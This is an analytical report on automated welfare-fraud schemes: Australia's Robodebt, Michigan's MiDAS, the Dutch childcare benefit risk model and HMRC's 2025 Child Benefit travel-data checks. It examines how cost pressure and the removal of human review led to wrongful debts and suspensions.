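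The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then supplied it with new advice that reached the opposite conclusion, falsely claiming that Human Services had changed the proposal in the meantime. The Royal Commission found that a colleague had pressured the lawyer who wrote the second advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, because important admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal trial.

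The Ombudsman's office relied on an assurance from the head of Social Services and reported in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. Its investigation should have stopped the scheme, but both departments kept citing the report to defend it, which made the scheme harder to challenge.

In 2016 and 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, overturned several debts based on averaging after recipients appealed. On 8 March 2017 it ruled in one case that an average was not enough evidence to establish a debt. Human Services did not appeal the ruling, but it also did not apply the reasoning to other recipients. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn that someone with the same kind of debt had won.

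Human Services also tried to avoid a court ruling. One recipient, Ms Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated it. The Royal Commission found that the government's strategy in her case was to prevent a judge from deciding whether averaging was lawful, and that it took similar steps when Deanna Amato brought a second case. By correcting individual debts, the department could concede a case while continuing to use averaging.

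The departments kept obtaining legal advice without acting on it. In August 2018 Social Services received draft advice from the law firm Clayton Utz that was likely to cause serious trouble for the scheme. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised. The government did not stop raising debts solely from averages until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, its most senior non-political legal adviser, had advised that the method did not comply with the law. Social Services' own lawyers had first warned the department five years earlier.

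### What the scheme saved and what it cost

The government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The scheme delivered an estimated A$406 million, less than 9 per cent of that. Setting it up, running it and winding it back cost about A$971 million, which left a net loss of A$565 million.

Some of this cost came from replacing the human work that automation was supposed to remove. The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary staff to answer inquiries from people who had received letters, whereas officials might once have checked payslips before the department sent them. The government did not want to employ more permanent public servants, so from 2018 the department also used workers from labour hire companies.

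Other published figures are much larger, but they measure different things, and most of the differences disappear once the components are separated. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the 2020 class action settlement at A$1.2 billion, while iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* puts it at A$1.8 billion. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* cites a savings target of only A$1.5 billion.

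| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| A$1.5 billion | Savings expected over five years from the original package of measures, of which Robodebt was one part |
| A$4.77 billion | Savings budgeted for the scheme over eight financial years, including later expansions |
| A$750 million | Money wrongly collected from 381,000 people |
| A$1.76 billion | All the cancelled debts, including those that people had already paid |
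| A$1.2 billion | The 2020 settlement as first announced: refunds, A$112 million in compensation and some of the unpaid debts |
| A$1.8 billion | The same settlement, apparently using the later and higher total for cancelled debts |
| A$548.5 million | The second settlement: A$475 million in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs |
| A$2.4 billion | Apparently the cancelled debts plus both settlements |

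Taxpayers lost an estimated A$1.1 billion or so on the scheme. This adds the second settlement, which the Royal Commission could not have counted in 2023, to the net loss of A$565 million. The A$2.4 billion total is a poor measure of the loss because most of it is debts the government had no right to collect, and it seems to leave out the A$971 million spent on the scheme itself.

The government at first paid very little compensation for the harm. The original A$112 million went to about 400,000 people, and Money magazine reports that more than half of them received less than A$300. The second settlement provides an average of A$3,800 each to about 125,000 claimants. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, they are due to receive it by the end of 2026, more than a decade after ministers approved the scheme. Officials weighing the cost of a human check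 in 2015 would not have had to cover these payments from their own budgets.

These totals do not include the worst harm, which was loss of life. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### Savings, attitudes and deference to ministers

There is strong evidence that the search for savings led to Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that the projected savings were a fundamental reason for including the proposal in the 2015 budget, even though officials had not tested it adequately and its designers did not think it was ready. The budget timetable was also too short for such a large and complex scheme. But short deadlines were common in budget preparation, so they alone cannot explain why officials concealed this proposal's legal problems.

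Attitudes to welfare recipients help explain why the government looked to them for money. The evidence showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, but ministers often failed to distinguish it from honest mistakes. Morrison presented himself as a "welfare cop", and Tudge spoke of "cracking down". When recipients complained publicly, Tudge used information about them in the media to discourage criticism. These attitudes made it easier to accept a process in which people had to disprove a debt. The government also abolished a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, and the Royal Commission saw no reason to treat recipients differently from other debtors.

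Deference to ministers affected the advice that officials gave. The Royal Commission's preface criticises the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". Deference and cost pressure are hard to separate here, because the minister had told officials, publicly and privately, that he wanted savings. Rivalry between departments made matters worse, as Human Services was reluctant to share information with Social Services, the department most likely to object.

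Cost explains why the scheme began better than why it continued. By 2017 officials had reason to know that it would never save what they had promised, and they were paying for extra staff to keep it going. An agency concerned only with its actual costs might have ended the scheme. But the government had already counted the expected savings in its plan to balance the budget, so ending the scheme would have left a gap in the accounts. It would also have embarrassed ministers who had praised the scheme and exposed officials who had hidden its legal problems.

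The Royal Commission inferred that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend independent legal advice because she knew that its executives did not want to hear the likely answer. A lack of money was not the reason, since in January 2017 the advice would have cost very little compared with running the scheme for almost three more years.

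## Michigan and the Netherlands: fraud detection expected to pay for itself

In 2013, two years before Robodebt, Michigan and the Netherlands began using new software to detect benefit fraud. Both governments were short of money and expected the software to bring in or save more than it cost. Michigan's software could issue fraud accusations and take money from people's wages without an official looking at the case. The Dutch software only selected claims for officials to check, but those checks could still ruin a family that had made a small mistake.

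### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

The 2008 financial crisis pushed unemployment in Michigan to 15.3 per cent, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). State auditors found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired technology companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), hoping to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue.

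The agency had already lost many of the people who could have checked the results. Before MiDAS began handling claims, the Small Business Association of Michigan's *Employers expect little help from the state in battling phony UI claims* reported that the agency's workforce had apparently shrunk by a third or more.

MiDAS opened for claimants in October 2013. It searched their records for discrepancies, decided whether they had committed fraud, and then intercepted their tax refunds and garnished their wages, according to the federal trial court in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Eastern District of Michigan, 2020). When it found a discrepancy, it flagged the claimant, sent out a questionnaire, and then applied logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules. Failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, the Sixth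 Circuit federal appeals court explained in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The Eastern District of Michigan noted that a person could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, but that the whole process could also run without human involvement.

A discrepancy could easily be innocent, for much the same reason as under Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. The state later found cases in which claimants had not earned the wages in the weeks they drew benefits.

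An unanswered questionnaire was even weaker evidence. MiDAS reviewed cases from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology, so some claimants may have moved or lost their records by the time they were sent questions about an old job. Fraud also requires intent, which neither silence nor a mismatch can establish. This was misplaced delegation, because the software decided whether someone had intended fraud and no official could stop the accusation before it took effect. Claimants could appeal afterwards, but by the summer of 2015 there was a backlog of 23,000 unemployment appeals, according to *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*.

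### Where the penalties went

Bridge Michigan's opinion article *Isn't unemployment enough of a burden without a kick from a robo-enforcer?* reports that MiDAS routinely imposed the maximum penalty of 400 per cent. A claimant who had received US$5,000 by honest mistake should have owed only that amount, but if MiDAS classified the mistake as fraud, the debt became US$25,000 before interest. Jason Doss, a Ford worker who insisted that he was innocent, lost a quarter of his pay for nearly two years. By February 2017 the agency had taken more than US$14,000 and said he still owed nearly US$70,000, Bridge Michigan reported.

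The Michigan League for Public Policy explains that repaid benefits went back into the trust fund that pays the unemployed, but penalties and interest went into a separate account. This account grew rapidly. The figures below come from *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a briefing for state legislators. Michigan's fiscal year starts in October, so 2013–14 was the first year of MiDAS.

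| Fiscal year | Revenue (US$ million) | Balance at end of year (US$ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2010–11 | 16.7 | 3.1 |
| 2012–13 | 26.7 | 35.1 |
| 2013–14 | 29.4 | 63.5 |
| 2014–15 | 47.7 | 110.0 |
| 2015–16 | 61.0 | 159.5 |
| 2016–17 | 31.2 | 159.9 |
| 2017–18 | 44.5 | 160.1 |

The rise from US$3.1 million to US$160.1 million exaggerates the effect of MiDAS. The balance had already grown more than elevenfold before the system launched, partly because the agency was spending very little of the money. The account also receives penalties and interest from employers who pay their contributions late. Annual revenue, a better guide, more than doubled between 2012–13 and 2015–16. Gielczyk could not tell how much of the increase came from people the state had wrongly accused.

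The agency itself gained little from the account. In 2016–17 it spent only US$1.2 million of the US$22.7 million that legislators had set aside for administration. The rest of the state government gained more, because legislators changed the law in 2015 so that the money could also pay for job training, and the state later moved US$10 million into its general budget. The state was therefore spending the penalties before it knew how many were justified, though this is not evidence that anyone gave MiDAS a quota of accusations.

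### What changed when a person was involved

Officials were still defending MiDAS in August 2015 as a way to save money and root out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). Bridge Michigan's article reports that the state's own auditor had found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud accusations were upheld. This was a strong reason to check the accusations that were not appealed, though it did not prove that 92 per cent of all accusations were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

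That August, the agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone. It then worked with the US Department of Labor to review 22,427 of these decisions and found no fraud in 20,965 (93 per cent), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Most accounts of MiDAS quote this error rate, but it comes from a partial review of computer-only decisions.

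The full review covered 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. Its results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
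| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the 85 per cent figure suggests, and its worst failure was to treat these overpayments as fraud.

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often, but this does not prove that investigators were good at catching errors. The review covered only cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out anyone they had cleared. If the software flags 100 people, of whom 15 have committed fraud, and penalises them all, 85 per cent of its findings are wrong. An investigator who cleared 73 of the 85 innocent people would be a valuable check, but if the other 12 were penalised along with the 15 guilty people, 44 per cent of the investigator's findings would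 still be wrong.

However, the agency did not refer cases to investigators at random, and may have sent them the more suspicious ones. If 56 per cent of the people in those cases had committed fraud, an investigator who approved every accusation without opening the file would also be wrong 44 per cent of the time. The published figures are therefore equally consistent with investigators reviewing cases carefully and with investigators approving every accusation unread.

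It is also unclear how much staff did in these cases. In May 2017 the agency said that roughly 28,000 cases had "some level of staff involvement" (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Three months later it put only 22,589 in this group, although the total number of cases under review had risen. Adding a person was not enough to prevent errors, since almost 10,000 wrong findings got past an investigator.

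The agency began refunding US$20.8 million in 2017. In a federal settlement that February, it had also agreed to write clearer forms and to keep delaying collection while a claimant appealed, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Claimants who wanted damages for lost homes and ruined credit waited much longer. In July 2022, the state's highest court ruled four to three that people could seek damages from Michigan for violations of their constitutional rights if the law gave them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). In January 2024, a judge approved a US$20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants, an average of roughly US$6,700 each. The approval came more than eight years after the state stopped deciding cases by computer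 alone.

### How the Dutch tax authority chose claims to check

Dutch childcare benefit covers up to 96 per cent of day-care costs for parents on low incomes. The tax authority pays it in advance and later works out what each family was due. When the government designed the system in 2004, its legal advisers at the Council of State recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it thought the benefits office should run like a machine and exceptions would get in the way, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry.

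Members of a tax authority anti-fraud team also blame this desire for a cheap system. In Beroepseer's *Het verhaal van het CAF-team* (2023), they write that politicians expected the benefits office to pay out huge advances automatically, with far too few staff and no upfront checks. They were defending their own conduct, but the inquiry supports part of their account. Until 2011 the office's computer systems were so poor that it could verify claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later.

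That left the system open to fraud. In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits, and politicians demanded a tougher response. The tax authority had just begun to use a "risk classification model", a machine learning system trained on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and added them up into a risk score. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It suspended payments to the applicants with the highest scores and sent their files to an official.

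The official could label an applicant a fraudster but could not see why the model had given a high score, which made it hard to judge whether the suspicion was reasonable. An official who does not know what looked wrong has to search the whole file for a fault, and childcare files often contained one. A government proposal from this period noted inaccuracies in the contracts or timesheets at most childminder agencies.

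### How a small mistake became a large debt

The tax authority could cancel a parent's entire childcare allowance over a minor fault, such as not signing the childcare contract or paying only part of the required contribution. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000 and the parents owed €1,000. If the parents paid only €900, they might have to return the full €9,000 because they were €100 short.

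Poorer parents faced larger debts because they had received more. The tax authority also assumed that anyone who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused them a personal repayment plan. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €375 a month in this example. The authority used the €3,000 threshold instead of judging each case individually so that it could get through thousands of requests for repayment plans more quickly.

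The risk model did not select all of these families. The anti-fraud team investigated childminder agencies, and the benefits office then stopped payments to all the parents who used an agency under suspicion. Hans Blokpoel, a senior tax official, said that 80 per cent of the people in these cases were "bad" and 20 per cent "good", but later admitted that this was an assumption. In one case, officials rather than software decided to stop payments to about 302 parents, more than a month before investigators visited the agency and found no evidence of fraud.

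### Did the fraud teams have to cover their own costs?

Amnesty International argues that the Dutch tax authority had to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its new methods, which gave it a "perverse incentive" to seize as much as possible whether or not the accusations were true. Official documents support much, but not all, of this claim.

The incentive began with an August 2013 plan, the Belastingdienst's *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (2013). The tax authority would receive €25 million a year for extra checks on childcare, housing and healthcare benefits. With the costs of other public bodies, the total came to €33 million, and the plan predicted long-term savings of €122.8 million a year. Under its "No show, no money" rule, applicants under suspicion would have to prove their entitlement before receiving an advance.

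Under the plan, advances were expected to be withheld from about 251,000 applicants a year. To avoid overstating the savings, the calculation assumed that only 40 per cent of them would not be entitled to the money. On that assumption, about 150,000 applicants a year would have to wait for money they were entitled to, some for up to six months. The calculation included no cost for these delays.

If the savings fell below €33 million, the tax authority also had to compensate the ministries whose budgets had paid for the checks, as the government told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2020). In 2015 and 2018 officials adjusted the number of claims they checked because they would otherwise have missed the target. The inquiry found that in December 2018 the head of the benefits office had to postpone decisions on 1,950 objections by six weeks, because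 the staff who should have handled them had been doing checks to meet the target.

Amnesty International is less accurate about what counted towards the savings target. The tax authority counted part of the money it had avoided paying out, but not money recovered from parents, so a family that had to return €9,000 did not help to meet the target. The government also denied that it set the benefits office's budget according to these results. The number of checks, about 33,000, was below the lowest estimate in the plan.

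Officials were also demanding full repayment before the 2013 plan. The target explains why they looked for more errors and why parents waited longer for answers to their objections, but not why the punishment was so harsh. Frans Weekers, then the responsible junior minister, told the inquiry that the plan was acceptable unless officials treated it as a target, which would make it a perverse incentive. The evidence suggests that officials did treat it as a target.

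A fixed target also puts more innocent people under suspicion as claims become more accurate. Suppose each corrected claim counts as €1,000 saved, so a target of €25 million requires 25,000 corrections. If half of the selected claims are wrong, officials have to check 50,000, including 25,000 correct ones. If only a quarter are wrong, they have to check 100,000, including 75,000 correct ones. The tax authority had this problem in 2018, when fewer of the claims it selected needed correcting and it expected to miss the target. It stopped measuring the savings early the next year.

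### When a wrong accusation counts as a saving

Both governments judged fraud detection partly by the money it produced. By that measure, a wrongful accusation counts as a success until someone overturns it. For example, if an agency accuses 100 people of owing €1,000 each when only 40 of them do, it records €100,000. If ten of the innocent people appeal and win, the total falls to €90,000, still more than double the €40,000 the agency was owed.

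The Dutch figures were also biased. About 8 per cent of the applicants whom the tax authority selected for checks were entitled to more money than they had asked for. The authority did not deduct these increases from its savings, so a check that raised a family's payment counted as zero savings rather than as a cost.

The Dutch agreed on a target in advance and at times moved staff to meet it. Michigan had hoped for more revenue, but its legislators began to rely on the penalties only after the penalties had piled up. The case that cost pressure weakened scrutiny in Michigan rests more on the smaller workforce and the decision to let a computer make accusations by itself than on revenue. A trained official with enough time could have prevented many of the errors by asking claimants what had happened.

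More time would have helped less in the Netherlands than in Michigan, because Dutch officials were applying a harsh rule that the courts upheld until October 2019. Parents could prove that they had made an honest mistake and still lose their entire childcare allowance. The parliamentary inquiry blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority.

Discrimination was also central to the Dutch scandal. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the risk model's use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory, and Amnesty International calls it racial profiling. Whether someone was Dutch affected their score, so the government's reply that asking this did not make nationality a risk factor is unconvincing. Officials also discriminated without the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The wish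 to save money does not explain why they searched by nationality.

The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused. By June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. Parliament still did not think it knew why the scandal had been possible, so it commissioned a second inquiry, which published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in 2024.

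## UK Child Benefit: a check dropped for want of trained staff

By August 2025, official inquiries had explained what went wrong in Australia and the Netherlands. That month HMRC, the British tax authority, expanded its scheme to find parents who had moved abroad but still drew Child Benefit. The 2024 pilot had checked payroll records at the start, but for the expansion HMRC moved this check to the end of the process because it had too few experienced staff to do it earlier. By the end of October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 families. About 14,400 of them were entitled to the money, according to a letter to MPs from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026).

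### What flight records can show

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK, but after approving a claim for a newborn, HMRC may not contact them again until the child turns 16. A family that emigrates without telling HMRC can therefore keep receiving payments for years. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC originally estimated that these payments cost between £10 million and £30 million a year, out of about £270 million lost to all fraud and error in Child Benefit.

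The Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, holds passenger details that airlines must send before a flight. It compared these with HMRC's list of claimants and sent back the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

The records show who intended to fly, so someone who falls ill at the departure gate still appears to have left. Britain does not collect border data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data on arrivals were not on the systems it used for sharing. At first the scheme covered only flights, so a family who flew out and came home by ferry still appeared to be abroad. The Home Office advised HMRC that a match could start an enquiry but could not establish where someone lived.

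### From the pilot to the rollout

The law that allowed HMRC and the Home Office to share data required them to run a pilot, which lasted from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and received 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 of these for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or already being under investigation.

Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. A British job during or after the supposed absence suggested that the family still lived in the UK. Reading the records took some judgement, because a former employer may pay a pension to someone who has emigrated, and a company director can be on a British payroll while living elsewhere. The check removed 527 people, or 12 per cent of the original matches. It could not help parents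 who were self-employed or had no job.

HMRC immediately stopped payments to the other 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC took the higher rate as support for stopping payments immediately, although 1,411 families had lost money they were entitled to while they proved their case.

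The rollout kept the immediate suspensions but changed three other parts of the process.

| Step | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel records searched | Previous 12 months | Previous five years |
| Payroll check | Before HMRC stopped payments | At the end of the enquiry |
| Payments | Stopped when the enquiry opened | Stopped when the enquiry opened |
| First form | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages, 73 questions after travel to the European Economic Area |

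HMRC sent the longer form to everyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some people who move there can still claim British Child Benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC wanted enough information to identify them. But it sent the form regardless of nationality, so a British family back from a week in Spain had to answer the same questions. HMRC had not tested the form or asked its own customer service specialists to help design it.

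The search came to cover five years of travel records without anyone deciding that it should. The share of claimants with a match stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the rollout had begun.

### Who moved the check, and why nobody objected

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people who had investigated tax credits, an older benefit that closed in April 2025. When their transfer was delayed, it used temporary staff instead and decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them to do at the start. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to move the check at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC told the National Audit Office that these staff had felt empowered to make the decision themselves.

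No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and no committee had to approve changes between the pilot and the rollout. An internal audit later found that nobody had formally assessed the risks of moving the check. Staff could have seen from the pilot's figures that, without the check, they would stop payments to roughly one extra person for every eight matches.

A cross-government board that reviews data sharing also had a chance to object. In June 2025, HMRC asked it to approve the wider scheme on the strength of the pilot, but did not mention that it had decided in May to move one of the pilot's main safeguards. The board approved the scheme on evidence from a process that HMRC no longer intended to use. HMRC considered the safeguard an internal matter, and the board's remit covered data sharing rather than what HMRC did with the results. The board told the National Audit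 Office that it would expect to hear about major changes.

Officials had also underestimated the harm. *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, published by the Northern Irish news site The Detail, describes a data protection assessment in which HMRC called the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable", and the likely harm "minimal". In the pilot, 46 per cent of the matches HMRC investigated were people still entitled to the benefit. In its equality assessment, HMRC expected only a small administrative burden for such families and didn't seem to give much weight to the loss of payments.

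HMRC did not at first give staffing as its reason. In the Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, a minister said HMRC had left out the check "in order to streamline the process". Marks gave MPs the same reason in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), and added that staff had wrongly judged that the change would make no material difference. Streamlining and staffing are compatible explanations, since a process without a skilled task is easier to expand, but only the staffing explanation shows that HMRC could have avoided the problem by waiting.

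### Was money the reason?

HMRC had a budget for the scheme. The government had funded 180 extra staff in its autumn 2024 budget, and the pilot had needed only 15 investigators, according to *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025). HMRC expected this work and some smaller checks to save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, a return of about 14 to 1. The government usually expects at least 3 to 1 from work against fraud and error. If better staffing had doubled the cost to £56 million, the return would still have been about 7 to 1.

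The forecast assumed savings of £128 million in the first year, and every month of delay would have reduced them, which gave HMRC a reason not to wait. But the National Audit Office found that staffing was the main reason for moving the check, and it does not report that anyone at the workshop mentioned the savings forecast. Pressure to deliver the savings on time is therefore a plausible cause, but there is much less evidence for it than in the Robodebt case.

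HMRC could have kept a check despite its shortage of experienced staff, either by starting with a simpler version or by opening only as many enquiries as those staff could handle. At the end of October 2025 it trained the new staff to run a simpler version, which looked only for continuing employment in the UK. By mid-November they had used it to restore 5,327 families' payments.

### Families who had to prove they lived in Britain

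Simon Pilbrow took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from Heathrow and back. Two years later, he recounts in The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his Child Benefit. Under the pilot scheme's rules, his trip would have been too old to cause a match. Even if it had caused one, a payroll check would probably have found his job at Tesco.

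HMRC told the National Audit Office that it made no automated decisions in such cases. Software matched the records, but a member of staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. Without the payroll check, these staff had little to go on except the travel record. The result resembled deference to the software, but the procedure caused it more than automation bias did, and warning staff to distrust the match would not have shown them who had a job.

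HMRC also expanded the rollout faster than it could learn from the results. Staff opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week for most of August and early September, then several thousand a week by October. HMRC realised something was wrong around mid-October, as calls from claimants increased and MPs and journalists raised cases. The following week it opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

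Families in Northern Ireland were especially likely to lose payments by mistake. Many fly out of Belfast but return through Dublin, and there are no passport checks at the land border, so the Home Office has no record of them coming home. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants there and found that 744 of them, or 90 per cent, were still eligible, according to Marks.

Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot might have included too few Northern Irish cases to reveal the problem. The pilot figures in The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* suggest that it included enough. The travel data had flagged 129 Northern Irish families, of whom only 28 had left. At the error rate for the whole pilot, about 59 of the 129 matches would have been wrong. The actual number was 101, a difference far too large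 to be due to chance, and separating the results by region would have revealed it.

People with local knowledge could have spotted the problem without any statistics. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to advise people on tax and benefits, said it would have warned HMRC about the effect on Northern Ireland if HMRC had told it about the scheme.

### Did the rollout find fewer ineligible claims?

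The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting every match that HMRC investigated, including people cleared by the payroll check.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
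| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

People cleared by the payroll check kept their payments during the pilot, but in the rollout they had already lost them by the time they were cleared. HMRC therefore wrongly suspended payments in 34 per cent of pilot cases and at least 59 per cent of rollout cases.

Most of those families would still have lost their payments if the payroll check had come first. It cleared 5,327 people in the rollout, but another 8,829 had to prove their eligibility in some other way. Some of them might have passed the check if they had not already contacted HMRC, but in the pilot it identified only 27 per cent of the eligible families. Stopping payments before asking any questions, as HMRC had also done in the pilot, probably did more harm than moving the check.

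Moving the check also cannot by itself explain why the share of ineligible claims fell from 54 to 38 per cent, because the comparison includes the people the check cleared in both stages. HMRC attributes the fall to its October decision to let people confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to prove, so some people who had emigrated may have kept their benefit. The simplified payroll check was also more lenient than the original.

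The longer search period may have caused a real fall in accuracy. A return record is more likely to be missing from five years of travel than from one, and five years can include absences from before a child was born. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed. The problem in Northern Ireland explains little of the overall fall, because only about 3 per cent of the enquiries were there.

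The number of ineligible claims is uncertain because it includes people who did not reply. In January 2026, Marks told the Treasury Committee that people with open enquiries who had not answered letters or calls were treated as having left the country. Marks's corrected figures show about 1,000 findings of ineligibility by the end of December 2025 and 9,600 by the end of February.

A family's failure to reply is better evidence here than an unanswered questionnaire was in Michigan, because a family that still lives in Britain and has just lost its payments has a strong reason to reply. But some people will be ill or will not receive the letter. In the pilot, about 14 per cent of findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. By July 2026, the rollout's total had fallen to about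 9,300.

### How the work moved to families

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had assumed for the year. It had expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims and found about 9,500. The assumed and estimated savings both work out at roughly £6,300 a claim, so the shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible claims, not from saving less on each.

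Moving the payroll check also shifted work from HMRC to families. An official could have looked for a parent's job in records HMRC already held. Instead, the parent had to find bank statements, travel tickets, a letter from the child's school and a medical record. Under Robodebt, people had similarly had to find old payslips.

An example with invented times shows how dropping the check can look like a saving. Suppose a payroll check takes an official 15 minutes and replying to HMRC takes a family three hours. Checking all 23,794 matches would take about 5,950 hours of staff time. Without the check, the 5,327 families it would have cleared spend about 16,000 hours proving their eligibility. That is more than twice the staff time saved, but an agency that counts only its own staff time records a saving of 5,950 hours.

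HMRC did not keep much of that saving. Its staff had to run the payroll check anyway on the enquiries still open, and a special team took calls from claimants. By February 2026 HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, almost one for each enquiry. In June it had still not calculated the cost of the repairs.

Families also had to manage without the money. At 2026–27 rates, a parent with two children receives £44.95 a week, so a four-week suspension would leave the family about £180 short. HMRC backdated the payments once it confirmed a family was eligible, but it could not tell the National Audit Office how long this took on average. At the end of December 2025, about 1,600 families that HMRC later found eligible were still waiting for confirmation.

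By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. When the auditors asked about claimants' experience, HMRC cited this low total and the low number of complaints. But the total is a poor measure of the harm, because families could get compensation only if they showed financial loss or distress, which meant more paperwork for people who had just had to prove where they lived.

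### The 2026 restart and HMRC's case for the data

HMRC began opening new enquiries in March 2026, at first only 50 a week, with a separate team checking how staff handled every case. It put the payroll check back at the start and gave families at least a month to reply. If they do not reply, HMRC suspends payments and allows another month before making a decision. It also shortened the forms, stopped asking for letters from schools and doctors, and let people send evidence online.

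Other changes dealt with faults in the matching. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC excluded people from Northern Ireland who had left through Ireland, and absences from before the child was born. A group led by a director now oversees the scheme.

The month's notice protects more people than the payroll check because it also covers parents who are self-employed or out of work. Families wrongly flagged by the data still bear the burden of proof. One advice group also warned that a month could be too short because HMRC's letters sometimes take weeks to arrive.

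HMRC has a good case for continuing to use the data. Even the badly run first rollout found thousands of people no longer entitled to the benefit, some of whom might otherwise have received it for years. The main alternative is to ask millions of parents to confirm regularly that they still live in Britain, which would put a small burden on almost everyone to find a few ineligible claims. HMRC has tested or considered other sources, including credit records and its own data on self-employed people, but has not found one that reliably improves the results. The National Audit Office also urged it not to abandon new methods because of this failure.

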